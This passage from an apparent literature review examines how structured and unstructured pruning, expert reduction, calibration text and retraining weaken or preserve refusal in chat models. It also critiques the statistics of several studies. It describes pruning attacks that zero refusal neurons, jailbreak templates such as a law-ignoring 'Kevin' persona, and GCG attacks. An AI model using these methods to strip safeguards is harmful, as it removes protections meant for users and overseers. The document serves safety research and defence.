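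Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran the five-round attack on four models and graded the answers on the StrongREJECT scale, where 0 means a refusal or a useless answer and 1 means a detailed, convincing harmful one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged between 0.66 and 0.69 from the second round onwards. The attack sets a neuron's gate or up weights to zero. Either change makes the neuron's output zero, just as deleting it would, so this evidence is closer to structured pruning than the experiments on scattered weights are.

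The effect on ordinary ability is less certain. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe it as negligible in earlier work, but they note that removing the whole set of safety-related neurons weakens a model on unrelated tasks. Without a control that removes the same share of neurons at random, it's hard to tell how much of the lost refusal comes from the particular neurons removed.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, also found that the MLPs matter most, but without deleting anything. They copied weights from an aligned model into an unaligned model of the same shape and counted how many harmful prompts it then refused. They used 90 prompts that the aligned model had refused and the unaligned one had answered. In a Qwen-based pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 63 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 17. In a Llama-based pair,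 the counts were 42 and 5. On each test set, copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights.

The MLP weights could also transfer over-refusal. The Qwen-based model refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts after receiving the MLP weights and none after receiving the attention weights. Size may explain part of the difference, because the MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B hold about four times as many weights as the attention layers.

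Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, starting each search with the block that added the most refusals. In all six searches, that block was layers 8 to 11. The researchers call this the middle of the network, though in models with 28 or 32 layers it is roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through. In five of the six searches, adding another aligned block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. As with pairs of neurons, the effect of one block alone doesn't reliably predict its effect in combination. Each search used only 30 prompts, so small differences between blocks may be noise.

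These findings are compatible with the large effect of single heads. Zhou and colleagues replaced the aligned model's attention weights with those of the base model and found that the aligned model remained almost as safe. Safety training may therefore mainly change the MLPs, which learn to turn information about a harmful request into a refusal. The heads that supply this information may already exist in the base model.

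### From chosen deletions to ordinary pruning

Targeted deletion can show that a model needs a small set of components to refuse. It can't show how likely a compression method is to remove them. Suppose that five heads matter for refusal and that a pruner removes 20% of all heads at random. Each of the five has an 80% chance of surviving, so the chance of losing at least one is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67.$$

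If losing any one of the five were enough to break refusal, about two thirds of such pruned models would be unsafe. But the heads may be able to replace one another. If refusal fails only when at least three are gone, the chance is much smaller:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k}\approx 0.06.$$

The risk thus depends heavily on how much redundancy the model has, which an experiment on one head can't measure. Silencing a fixed set of heads in Llama-2-7B-chat had almost no effect, which suggests that this model has some redundancy.

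The calculation also assumes that the pruner removes each head independently. In models with grouped-query attention, the pruner may have to remove several heads together. If all five important heads belonged to one group, the chance of losing any would be only 20%, but the model would lose all five if it lost one.

Real pruning methods do not choose weights at random, and the results from Wei and colleagues suggest that the methods' choices could either protect refusal or damage it. Many of the weights most important to refusal were also important to ordinary language, so a pruner would tend to keep them. But the set of fewer than 3% of weights mattered for refusal and much less for ordinary tasks, so a pruner calibrated on general text might not keep it. Only experiments that prune whole models can show which tendency is stronger.

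Ordinary compression removes far more of a model than these experiments do, so it is more likely to damage general ability along with refusal.

Retraining can also change refusal. Wei and colleagues trained the unpruned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 examples from Alpaca, after which it answered 94% of harmful requests. When they kept the roughly two thirds of its weights most important to safety fixed during training, it still answered 89%. A pruned model could therefore lose its refusals during retraining even if pruning had removed none of the components that supported them.

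### Training refusal to rely on more components

Developers may be able to make refusal less fragile by training a model to refuse while some of its components are missing. Huang and colleagues switched off a random half of the attention heads in every layer during training on harmful requests, and left all heads on for ordinary requests. After this training, harmful answers rose much more gradually as they removed heads.

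The trained models also resisted jailbreak prompts better. Across four models and four types of jailbreak, the original models gave harmful answers in 38% to 100% of cases, and the trained models in 0% to 21%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, three models lost about one point and the fourth was unchanged. Refusal rates on harmless prompts rose or fell by about two points at most. The main comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't separate the effect of switching off heads from the effect of extra safety training.

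Dashtbani and Dmitrienko apply the same idea to neurons in a method they call Addition by Subtraction. They delete the neurons most important to refusal a few at a time, train the model to refuse without them, and restore them all at the end. They then choose neurons again in the trained model and repeat the pruning attack, so a model whose refusals had moved to another small set of neurons would fail the test.

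The table gives results before and after this training. The two pruning columns use the StrongREJECT scale. For the five-round attack, each prompt's score is its highest across all rounds. The jailbreak column averages results across ten types of prompt.

| Model | Five-round pruning | Second pruning attack | Jailbreak prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 42% → 13% | 2% → 4% |
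| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 48% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 53% → 33% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 69% → 27% | 3% → 1% |

The protection is uneven. The second pruning attack still scored 0.37 on the smaller Llama and 0.44 on Qwen. The effect on ordinary ability also varied by model. On two tests of common sense, Gemma lost 1.5 and 2.3 points, while Llama-3-8B gained more than two points on each. The researchers also report gains in truthfulness. The figures for harmless prompts come from 100 XSTest questions, and the training data included the other 150 harmless questions from the same set, so over-refusal could be higher on less familiar prompts.

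The method in *Mask2Shield* masks safety-related neurons only while the model learns to refuse harmful requests. On harmless requests, the full model learns to reproduce its original answers, to keep it from refusing everything. The training used about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples. Across ten models, pruning attacks succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 prompts before this training and on 1 to 44 after it. The attacker again chose the neurons afresh after training.

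Scores on four ability tests generally held up, with the largest losses in Gemma. Because a model trained this way has learned to refuse without the neurons that mattered most, it should also keep refusing after ordinary compression, which removes parts of the model less selectively. This is an inference, because the attacks remove a small set of neurons, while compression may remove a fifth or more of the model.

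## Experiments that prune whole aligned models

The direct way to learn how ordinary compression affects refusal is to give a whole aligned model the same harmful requests before and after pruning. Researchers have rarely done this with structured pruning. There seems to be only one published refusal test of a chat model with heads, neurons or hidden dimensions removed, and that model skips parts of itself while running rather than being permanently smaller. Apart from broad trustworthiness scores, there appear to be no refusal or jailbreak tests of chat models pruned with LLM-Pruner, SliceGPT or FLAP, another method that removes heads and neurons. The absence of such tests is less certain for models made with NVIDIA's Minitron method or with Sheared LLaMA, which follows pruning with more pretraining.

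### Width pruning while the model runs

The only test is *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025), which pruned Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. It builds on Probe Pruning, an existing method that keeps the whole model in memory but chooses which parts to compute for each batch of prompts. Probe Pruning runs a small sample of the hidden states, called the probe, a few layers ahead. It then combines the resulting activations with stored scores from general web text and skips the lowest-scoring input channels.

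An input channel of the MLP's down matrix is a neuron. An input channel of the attention output matrix is one entry in a head's result, so the method thins heads out without deleting them whole. It leaves the first six layers and the last three alone. The score of channel $k$ is

$$I_k=\Big\|\big\{\,|W_{i,k}|^2\,\|X_k\|_2^2\,\big\}_i\Big\|_2,$$

where $X_k$ holds the channel's activations and $W_{i,k}$ is the weight from the channel to output entry $i$. A channel scores high if it is active and has large outgoing weights, whatever the text is about.

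Patel and colleagues added a safeguard and called the result Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. Beforehand, they recorded how active each channel was on harmful and on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts. When new prompts arrive, the method scales the probe's activations to sum to one and compares this distribution $p$ with each stored record $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

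A smaller number means the two are more alike. If the new prompts look more like the harmful record, the method first reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then fills the rest by the ordinary score. (The paper's formula for this rule has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since the description and the diagram both match the version given here.) With 10,000 channels and a pruning ratio of 0.3, the model computes 7,000. The method reserves 3,000 of those places and fills the other 4,000 by the ordinary score.

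At that ratio, the safety-aware version of Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 38% for plain Probe Pruning and 32% when the researchers removed channels at random. The paper's abstract reports the improvement over plain Probe Pruning as 50%, which is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 19 percentage points. The relative gains on the other two models were smaller, at 37% and 13%. The paper attributes both the 50% and the 37% gains to Llama-2, so one of them probably belongs to Qwen.

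A more serious gap is that the paper gives no refusal rate for any unpruned model. If the unpruned Llama refused 60% of these prompts, the safety-aware version kept nearly all of its refusals, but if it refused 95%, the safety-aware version lost 40% of them and plain Probe Pruning lost 60%. Patel and colleagues include unpruned models in a table of accuracy scores, which measure how well a model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. But they set the unpruned models' scores to 1.000, assuming that a pruned model can't do better than its parent, so the table could never show that pruning made a model safer.

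| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, safety-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.15 | 0.702 | 0.808 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.3 | 0.624 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.15 | 0.891 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.3 | 0.820 | 0.858 |

The damage grows with the pruning ratio and is smaller in Qwen, which has twice as many parameters. The figures are rough, since the paper reports one entry as 0.575 in its text and 0.624 in its table.

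The toxicity results include the unpruned Llama, which scored about 0.0075 on an automatic scorer that rates how offensive a text sounds. Plain Probe Pruning raised the score to as much as 0.044, at a pruning ratio of 0.2, while the safety-aware version stayed close to the original. But politely worded instructions for a crime would also score low. Patel and colleagues suspect that toxicity falls again at high pruning ratios only because the text becomes flatter and less coherent.

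Targeted deletion left open whether ordinary pruning scores tend to protect refusal or discard it. Across the three models, plain Probe Pruning left a refusal rate about 18% to 31% higher than random removal did, so channels that matter for ordinary text seem to matter for refusal as well. Reserving channels raised refusal further, which suggests that the ordinary score still removed some channels that refusal needed. The study includes no test of knowledge or reasoning, so it can't show how much general ability the models lost or whether refusal suffered more than other abilities.

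The safeguard works only if it recognises a harmful prompt. Many jailbreaks disguise harmful prompts, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard will miss some. They also ran prompts in batches of 20, and if the method makes one choice per batch, a single harmful request among 19 harmless ones might not trigger the safeguard. A developer who deletes channels permanently cannot turn the safeguard on only for harmful prompts, and would have to keep the reserved channels for every prompt.

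### A permanently smaller chat model

In an appendix to his study of Llama-3.2, Martra permanently removed 40% of the MLP neurons from a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, without retraining it. He did not test it on harmful requests. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format, fell from 36.4% to 14.6%. The base model scored 15.2% with the same share of neurons removed. On school mathematics, the chat model fell from 33.9% to 1.7%, and the pruned base model scored 2.1%. Instruction training had put the chat model 26 points ahead of the base model on IFEval and 27 points ahead on mathematics, and pruning erased both leads.

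Martra suggests that instruction training mainly changes neurons whose weights span a narrow range, which are the neurons his method deletes first. Safety training works similarly, so if he is right, the method would also put refusal at risk. A simpler explanation is that the pruned chat model had lost nearly everything the tests could measure, since it scored 26.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Two models in that condition will score alike however they differed before pruning. The evidence also comes from one small model and one way of choosing neurons.

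### Removing whole layers

The clearest before-and-after figures come from depth pruning. Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from four instruction-trained models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed the hidden state least. The unpruned models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts. After pruning, but before any retraining, they refused 29% to 51%.

Other abilities declined more. The table shows the share of each score that remained after pruning, corrected for chance. A negative figure means the pruned model did slightly worse than guessing.

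| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Calling software functions | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| School mathematics | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Producing valid structured data | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Knowledge | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
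| Following instructions | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |

Dhoka and colleagues ranked the six abilities by damage in each of the four models and averaged the ranks. Safety came fifth, and only instruction following was damaged less. Safety did not fail first in any model. The rankings were moderately consistent across models, with a Kendall's W of 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

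The form of the tests probably explains part of the order. A function call earns nothing unless its name and arguments are all correct, and a solution in mathematics can fail at any step. Suppose that a damaged model gets each token right 99% of the time. It will finish a five-token opening to a refusal 95% of the time, but a 100-token solution only 37% of the time, since

$$0.99^5\approx 0.95,\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

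Many of the calls failed for this mechanical reason. The pruned Llama wrote machine-readable calls for only 6% of the prompts, and the pruned Qwen wrote none.

Whether safety "fails first" also depends on which ability a developer compares it with. After pruning, SmolLM2 kept 68% of its above-chance knowledge score and 29% of its safety score. Its raw knowledge score was 87% of the unpruned model's, so a developer who tested only knowledge might have judged it fit to release. The knowledge comparison means little for two of the other models, which scored only 7 and 11 points above chance before pruning.

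Dhoka and colleagues chose how many layers to remove so that the damage would be large but still measurable. Removing four layers from Llama instead of two left five of the six abilities at chance. Few developers would release a model that can't do arithmetic, so lighter pruning matters more in practice, but there is little evidence about it. After losing a single layer, Llama kept 35% of its raw mathematics score and at least 75% of every other raw score. Random guessing already gives a high safety score, so keeping 75% of that score could still mean a substantial loss.

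### Failed attempts and real harm

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still be unable to help with them. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals but did not judge whether the other answers were harmful. A model that has lost most of its mathematical ability may be just as bad at explaining how to make a dangerous chemical.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, separated refusals from failed attempts, though they used unstructured pruning. They set 25% of the weights to zero in three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and tested them on two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer on a six-point scale. The changes were small. On one set, the average rating fell from 2.92 to 2.88 or 2.84, depending on the pruning method, for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1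 into Llama-3.1-8B. The average for QwQ-32B, a larger model, rose from 3.46 to about 3.6.

When pruning or another form of compression lowered harm ratings, it was usually because the models tried to comply but produced something useless, and rarely because they refused more often. After pruning, QwQ-32B's harm ratings rose, and it also scored slightly higher on competition mathematics. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that the harmfulness of a model's answers depends on its ability, but the evidence is weak because there were so few prompts and the changes were so small.

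If this also holds for structured pruning, a heavily pruned model that rarely refuses may do little harm before it is retrained. It becomes dangerous if a developer retrains it and restores its abilities but not its refusals.

### Refusal can weaken while knowledge holds

Ability does not always degrade first in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A developer can speed the model up by running fewer experts per token. The stored model keeps all its weights, but each token passes through a narrower network, much as it does under Probe Pruning.

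In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) cut the number of experts used per token by up to about a third in nine chat models. They gave each model 472 harmful requests in a jailbreak template that forbids apologies and disclaimers. In three models, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose significantly, while accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points. The share rose most in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 46.6% to 65.0%, when the model went from four experts per token to three. It rose by 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

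These results are better supported than most in this field. The researchers compared the same prompts with and without the reduction. To measure how much scores vary without it, they also reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, and scores moved by at most 2.75 points. Two annotators who did not know which setting had produced each answer put Qwen1.5-MoE's rise at 13.6 points, which is smaller than the automatic judge's 18.4 but still large. Running fewer experts does not always make a model less safe, however. Two models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer, and four others did not become significantly less safe.

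The three weakened models don't scale up the remaining experts when others drop out, so the MLP as a whole contributes less to the hidden state. None of the four models that do rescale became significantly less safe. Lack of rescaling can't be the full explanation, because two other models also lack it and didn't become significantly less safe. Still, its effect seems worth testing in width pruning, since deleting neurons can shrink the MLP's output in the same way.

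Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also traced the damage mostly to the processing of the prompt and the first generated token. When they ran all the experts on these and the reduced number afterwards, at most 0.9 points of the rise remained. Whether a model refuses seems to be determined almost as soon as it starts to answer, so a small disturbance at that moment can turn a refusal into a full answer that the model is still able to write. In the depth-pruned models, the disturbance was large enough to ruin long answers too.

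The two studies differ in many other ways. Dhoka and colleagues removed parts outright from very small models and tested them with plain requests, while the mixture-of-experts models had 7 to 57 billion parameters and were tested with a jailbreak. Together, the studies suggest that light compression can weaken refusal in some models before scores on a knowledge test change, and that heavy compression does the most damage to exact, multi-step tasks.

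### Calibration text

Whether refusal survives may depend on the text that a pruning method uses to score components. Most methods average a component's contribution over that text. Let $q$ be the share of harmful requests in it, $s_h$ a component's score on those requests and $s_o$ its score on everything else. The overall score is

$$s=(1-q)\,s_o+q\,s_h.$$

If a pruning method deletes every neuron with an average score below 1, a neuron that scores 0.1 on ordinary text and 10 on harmful requests would be kept only if harmful requests made up more than about 9% of the calibration text. At 1%, its average would be only 0.2. A few refusals among a thousand samples would therefore not be enough to keep it, which is an argument for reserving places, as Patel and colleagues did, instead of adding a little safety text to the mixture.

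There is good evidence that calibration text changes what a structurally pruned model can do. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes four pruned versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that differed only in their calibration text. Each version had 30% of the original model's experts deleted and was then stored at lower precision.

| Calibration text | School maths | Hard maths | Coding (HumanEval) | Coding (MBPP) | Knowledge | Following instructions |
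|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method's standard mixture | 88.3% | 53.9% | 71.3% | 14.8% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| General web text (C4) | 89.8% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Code only | 89.1% | 55.7% | 66.5% | 51.6% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Mathematics only | 89.6% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 26.4% | 80.4% | 81.5% |

The model calibrated on general web text had the best knowledge score of the four, but by far the worst results on HumanEval and hard mathematics. A developer who tested only knowledge and school mathematics would have picked it. Refusal was not tested, but like coding it is a specialised behaviour that appears rarely in general web text, so it could plausibly suffer in the same way. However, calibrating on mathematics gave the best HumanEval score, better than calibrating on code, and the standard mixture did very badly on the other coding test. Adding refusals to the calibration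 text might therefore help refusal more or less than expected.

The most direct test of refusal used unstructured pruning. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili set half the weights of two Llama chat models to zero with Wanda, which scores a weight by its size and the activity of its input. They calibrated Wanda once on harmful requests paired with Llama-2's refusals, and once on Alpaca instructions with everything related to safety filtered out. The table shows how many of 100 held-out harmful requests the models answered, with and without a jailbreak string attached.

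| | Unpruned | Calibrated on refusals | Calibrated on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain request | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B, jailbreak string | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain request | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, jailbreak string | 1% | 4% | 13% |

The choice of calibration text had little effect on how often the pruned models answered plain requests, but a clear effect on how often they answered jailbreaks. In both models, calibrating on refusals prevented about three quarters of the increase in answered jailbreaks that occurred when calibrating on ordinary instructions. The unpruned Llama-2 probably answered more plain requests than jailbreaks because the plain requests lacked the model's usual chat format.

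The benefit could be smaller in practice, because the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, AdvBench, and resemble each other. The counts are also small and come from matching refusal phrases, which may err more on a pruned model's answers. The result also comes from pruning scattered weights. Preserving refusal is easier when a method can keep the few weights in a neuron that matter for it than when it must keep or delete the whole neuron.

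Pruning methods that use no calibration text cannot favour refusal. One such method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. When Chhabra and Khalili used it to remove half of Llama-2's weights, the share of plain requests the model answered rose from 16% to 60%.

Earlier work had found that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in its hidden state, which researchers estimate as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and for harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili also found such a direction in every pruned model. Erasing it made the model answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Pruning had weakened this mechanism but not destroyed it, so a developer may be able to strengthen it again without teaching refusal from scratch.

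The two researchers link the loss of safety to a shift in where this direction is easiest to find, but their own results fit that explanation poorly. In the Llama-3 version calibrated on ordinary instructions, the direction stayed in the same layer and at the same token position. That version still answered more jailbreak prompts than the one calibrated on refusals, in which the direction had moved.

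In the depth-pruning study, Dhoka and colleagues scored layers on 126 examples, a sixth of which came from a set of harmful and harmless requests with the parent model's own answers. Refusal of unsafe prompts still fell steeply in all four models, which suggests that calibration alone isn't enough to preserve it. Better calibration text can't help much because a method that removes layers has only 16 to 28 to choose from, and each serves many purposes.

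### Retraining text

The choice of retraining text can matter more than the pruning itself. Retraining adjusts the weights to reduce error on its examples. If none of them is a harmful request, retraining doesn't penalise the model for answering one, and examples that always end in a helpful answer may push the model towards answering everything. Wei and colleagues saw this in an unpruned Llama, which answered almost any harmful request after training on 100 ordinary instructions.

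Only Dhoka and colleagues closely examine how the retraining mixture affects refusal after structured pruning. They built six sets of examples, one for each of five skills and one general, using answers written by the unpruned model. The safety set combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. They then retrained each pruned model on one million tokens, divided among the sets in different ways.

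Three of these mixtures can be compared on Qwen2.5-1.5B because the researchers retrained the same kind of small added weight matrices in every layer for all three. The first mixture gave each set an equal share. The second gave larger shares to the sets for the abilities that pruning had damaged most. For the third, a planning program ran short trial retrainings and chose the shares predicted to raise the scores most, which left out the safety set entirely.

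| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Share of safety examples | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | – | 97% | 51% |
| Planned mixture | 0% | 50% | 6% |
| Mixture by damage | about 5% | about 68% | 9% |
| Equal shares | 17% | about 99% | 59% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from other numbers in the study. The refusal rates come from the combined safety score and the rate on harmless prompts. The 5% share comes from the damage to each ability on the test questions, but the researchers set the shares using a separate set of questions.

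Without safety examples, the retrained model refused half of the unsafe prompts. Since no pruned model in the study refused fewer than 29%, retraining added at most 21 percentage points. Its function-calling score recovered from zero to 58% of the parent's, and its structured-data score from 4% to 77%. This should worry developers because the model regained useful abilities without regaining most of its refusal.

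With equal shares, the pruned model fully regained its refusal of unsafe prompts, but also its parent's tendency to refuse harmless ones. It had learned from the parent's answers, and the parent refused about half of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Longer training did not fix this, and after 4.48 million tokens the model still refused 52% of these prompts.

The mixture with a small share of safety examples may have produced the best of the three models. That model's refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts differ by about 59 percentage points, compared with 46 for the parent and 44 for the model from the planned mixture. One model and 200 prompts are too few to recommend a 5% share of safety examples as a rule. That mixture would also have contained more safety text if the calculation had corrected the safety score for chance.

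The planning program left out the safety examples and used the tokens for other data because copying the parent could not raise the safety score by much. That score averages refusals of unsafe prompts with answers to harmless ones, and the parent scored only 0.73 because it refused too many harmless prompts. A model that refused half as many unsafe prompts but answered nearly all the harmless ones scored 99% as high. Anyone who lets an optimiser choose retraining data by such an average could therefore remove half of a model's refusals of unsafe prompts and see almost no change in the score.

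The pattern was similar in SmolLM2. Retraining on a text mixture with equal shares produced a model that refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones, while a version of the planned mixture produced one that refused 43% and 8%. In the Llama model, the planning program also changed which weights the retraining adjusted, so the effect of the text alone is unclear.

A developer could keep a pruned model from copying its parent's over-refusal by removing needless refusals from the parent's answers before retraining. Dhoka and colleagues kept mathematics examples only if the answer was correct and structured-data examples only if a program could read them, but they describe no filter for needless refusals. Testing one would take little extra work.

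All of these tests used plain requests. No one seems to have retrained a structurally pruned chat model and then tested it against jailbreaks. The retrained Qwen model that refused 99% of unsafe prompts might still answer them if a jailbreak string were added, as the lightly pruned models of Wei and colleagues did.

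## The claim that moderate pruning strengthens refusal

In most of the whole-model experiments, pruning weakened refusal or left it roughly unchanged. But *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) reported that Llama-2-7B-chat refused more jailbreak prompts after losing a modest share of its attention weights. This pruning was unstructured, meaning that it set individual weights to zero and removed no heads, neurons or hidden dimensions. The result therefore can't show that structured pruning would make a model safer.

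### Which weights the researchers removed

They chose the weights with Wanda, which gives the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over the calibration text. A large weight can score low if its input is usually close to zero. Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and sets the lowest-scoring share of them to zero. Each output in Llama-2-7B-chat's attention matrices has 4,096 incoming weights, so a pruning ratio of 20% sets 819 of them to zero.

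Hasan and colleagues pruned 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights without retraining the models. Attention weights make up roughly a third of Llama-2-7B-chat, so pruning 20% of them removes only about 6% of the whole model. The researchers also tried pruning only the MLPs and pruning all layers, but the model resisted jailbreaks best when they pruned only attention. Structured compression often gets much of its savings from the MLPs, so the setting that worked best for safety is far from what a developer would choose to make a model cheaper to run.

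### Results in three models

The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, drugs and other dangerous practices, and unlawful activities. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. In some templates, the user asks the model to play a role. In others, the user disguises the task as a different kind of work or claims special authority.

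One template tells the model to answer as Kevin, an internet user who ignores laws and ethics. When the researchers used it to ask for combinations of drugs, the unpruned Llama-2-7B-chat listed several. The version with 20% of its attention weights pruned also began its answer as Kevin, but then refused.

Across the five categories, Llama-2-7B-chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5%, presumably at 20% pruning, where its jailbreak resistance peaked. At 30%, it was less resistant than the unpruned model. Vicuna-7B improved less, and Mistral-7B barely changed.

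It is unclear whether the 8.5% rise is in percentage points or relative to the unpruned model's refusal rate. The paper has no table of refusal rates for this test, and its bar charts have no value labels. If the unpruned Llama refused 60% of the prompts, a rise of 8.5 points would take it to 68.5%, while a relative rise of 8.5% would take it to about 65%.

Incoherent output can't explain the rise in refusals, because the researchers counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks. A model too damaged to write a useful answer would therefore look less safe. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into refused, incomplete and correct, and it matched the human labels on all 59 validation examples. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, which could matter if it made more errors on one model's answers than on the other's.

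The main gap is that the researchers did not measure refusals of harmless prompts. The pruned Llama may just have become more likely to refuse prompts in general. Five of their seven ability tests are multiple-choice, so they would reveal little about this. The researchers could have tested for it by putting harmless tasks into the same ten templates.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps more when a model is safer to begin with. Llama-2-7B-chat, the only one of the three models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, refused the most jailbreaks before pruning and gained the most from it. Mistral refused the fewest and gained the least. Three models are very few for such a conclusion, and pruning may have left Mistral's refusals unchanged because it changed little else about the model. On Wikipedia text, pruning 20% of the attention weights raised perplexity,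 a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 3.1% for Llama and 2.7% for Vicuna, but by only 0.05% for Mistral. Even pruning 30% raised Mistral's perplexity by just 0.1%.

### Statistical strength

The 2,250 prompts come from only ten templates, so for a claim about jailbreaks in general, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 2,250. If pruning made the model refuse every task in one template that it had always obeyed before, its overall refusal rate would rise by 10 percentage points, more than the whole reported gain. The paper reports no confidence interval or significance test for this result.

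The researchers also put requests from AdvBench into their templates and gave the resulting 5,720 prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Attention weights pruned | Prompts refused | Prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,699 | 21 |
| 10% | 5,704 | 16 |
| 20% | 5,706 | 14 |
| 30% | 5,695 | 25 |

The order matches the main test, with the best result at 20% pruning and the worst at 30%. But the unpruned model already refused 99.6% of the prompts, so it had almost no room to improve. The gain at 20% pruning is seven refusals, or 0.12 percentage points. If the two models had received separate samples of prompts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time.

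Both models received the same prompts, so a paired test would be more sensitive than an unpaired one. The paper gives only totals, which show that seven more prompts changed from compliance to refusal than changed the other way. This difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if at most one prompt had changed from refusal to compliance.

The last test used GCG, an automated attack that optimises a jailbreak string. The researchers ran it for 500 steps on each of the first ten AdvBench requests and labelled the answers by hand. The attack succeeded on four requests with the unpruned Llama, five with 10% of the weights pruned, four with 20%, none with 30% and four with 40%. The researchers report p = 0.03 for the drop from four to none and call the improvement statistically significant.

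Their p-values match those of a z-test for two proportions, which relies on an approximation that is poor for samples of ten. Fisher's exact test needs no such approximation. If pruning had no effect, the four successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the twenty attempts. The chance that all four would fall in the unpruned model's ten attempts is $\binom{10}{4}/\binom{20}{4}$, and a two-sided test doubles this to include the opposite result:

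$$p=2\times\frac{210}{4845}\approx 0.09.$$

The researchers also compared four pruned models with the original, which gave them four chances of a false positive. Multiplying the p-value by four, the usual simple way to correct for this, raises it to about 0.35. A paired test doesn't help, because only four requests changed outcome. If pruning had no effect, the chance that all four would change in the same direction would be $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$, even before the correction.

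No successes in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that GCG is a stronger attack than the handwritten templates, so more pruning is needed to resist it. That could be true, but chance is a simpler explanation, because at 30% pruning the model did worse than the unpruned version in both other tests, and at 40% the attack succeeded as often as it had originally.

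### Pruning as regularisation

The researchers attribute the gain to regularisation, which they think helps the model's refusals carry over to unfamiliar prompts such as jailbreaks. They support this with measurements of attention and perplexity in the Llama model and with a simulation of linear regression.

Hasan and colleagues first measured how widely the model's attention is spread, using its entropy, $-\sum_j \alpha_j\log\alpha_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention that goes to token $j$. Entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and highest when it is spread evenly. Pruning made attention only slightly sharper. In their published charts, the average entropy fell by roughly 0.035 at most, while attention spread evenly over 200 tokens has an entropy of about 5.3.

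They then asked whether the sharper attention falls on the harmful task or on the jailbreak text around it. For a prompt whose harmful task consists of the tokens $T$, in a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads in each, their measure amounts to

$$\text{IgnoreJailbreak}=\frac{1}{LH\,|T|}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in T}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}.$$

The share of the task tokens' attention that goes to themselves or other task tokens peaked at a pruning ratio of 20%, as refusals did. But it stayed between about 2.6% and 3.3%, so roughly 97% of their attention went to the rest of the prompt in every version of the model.

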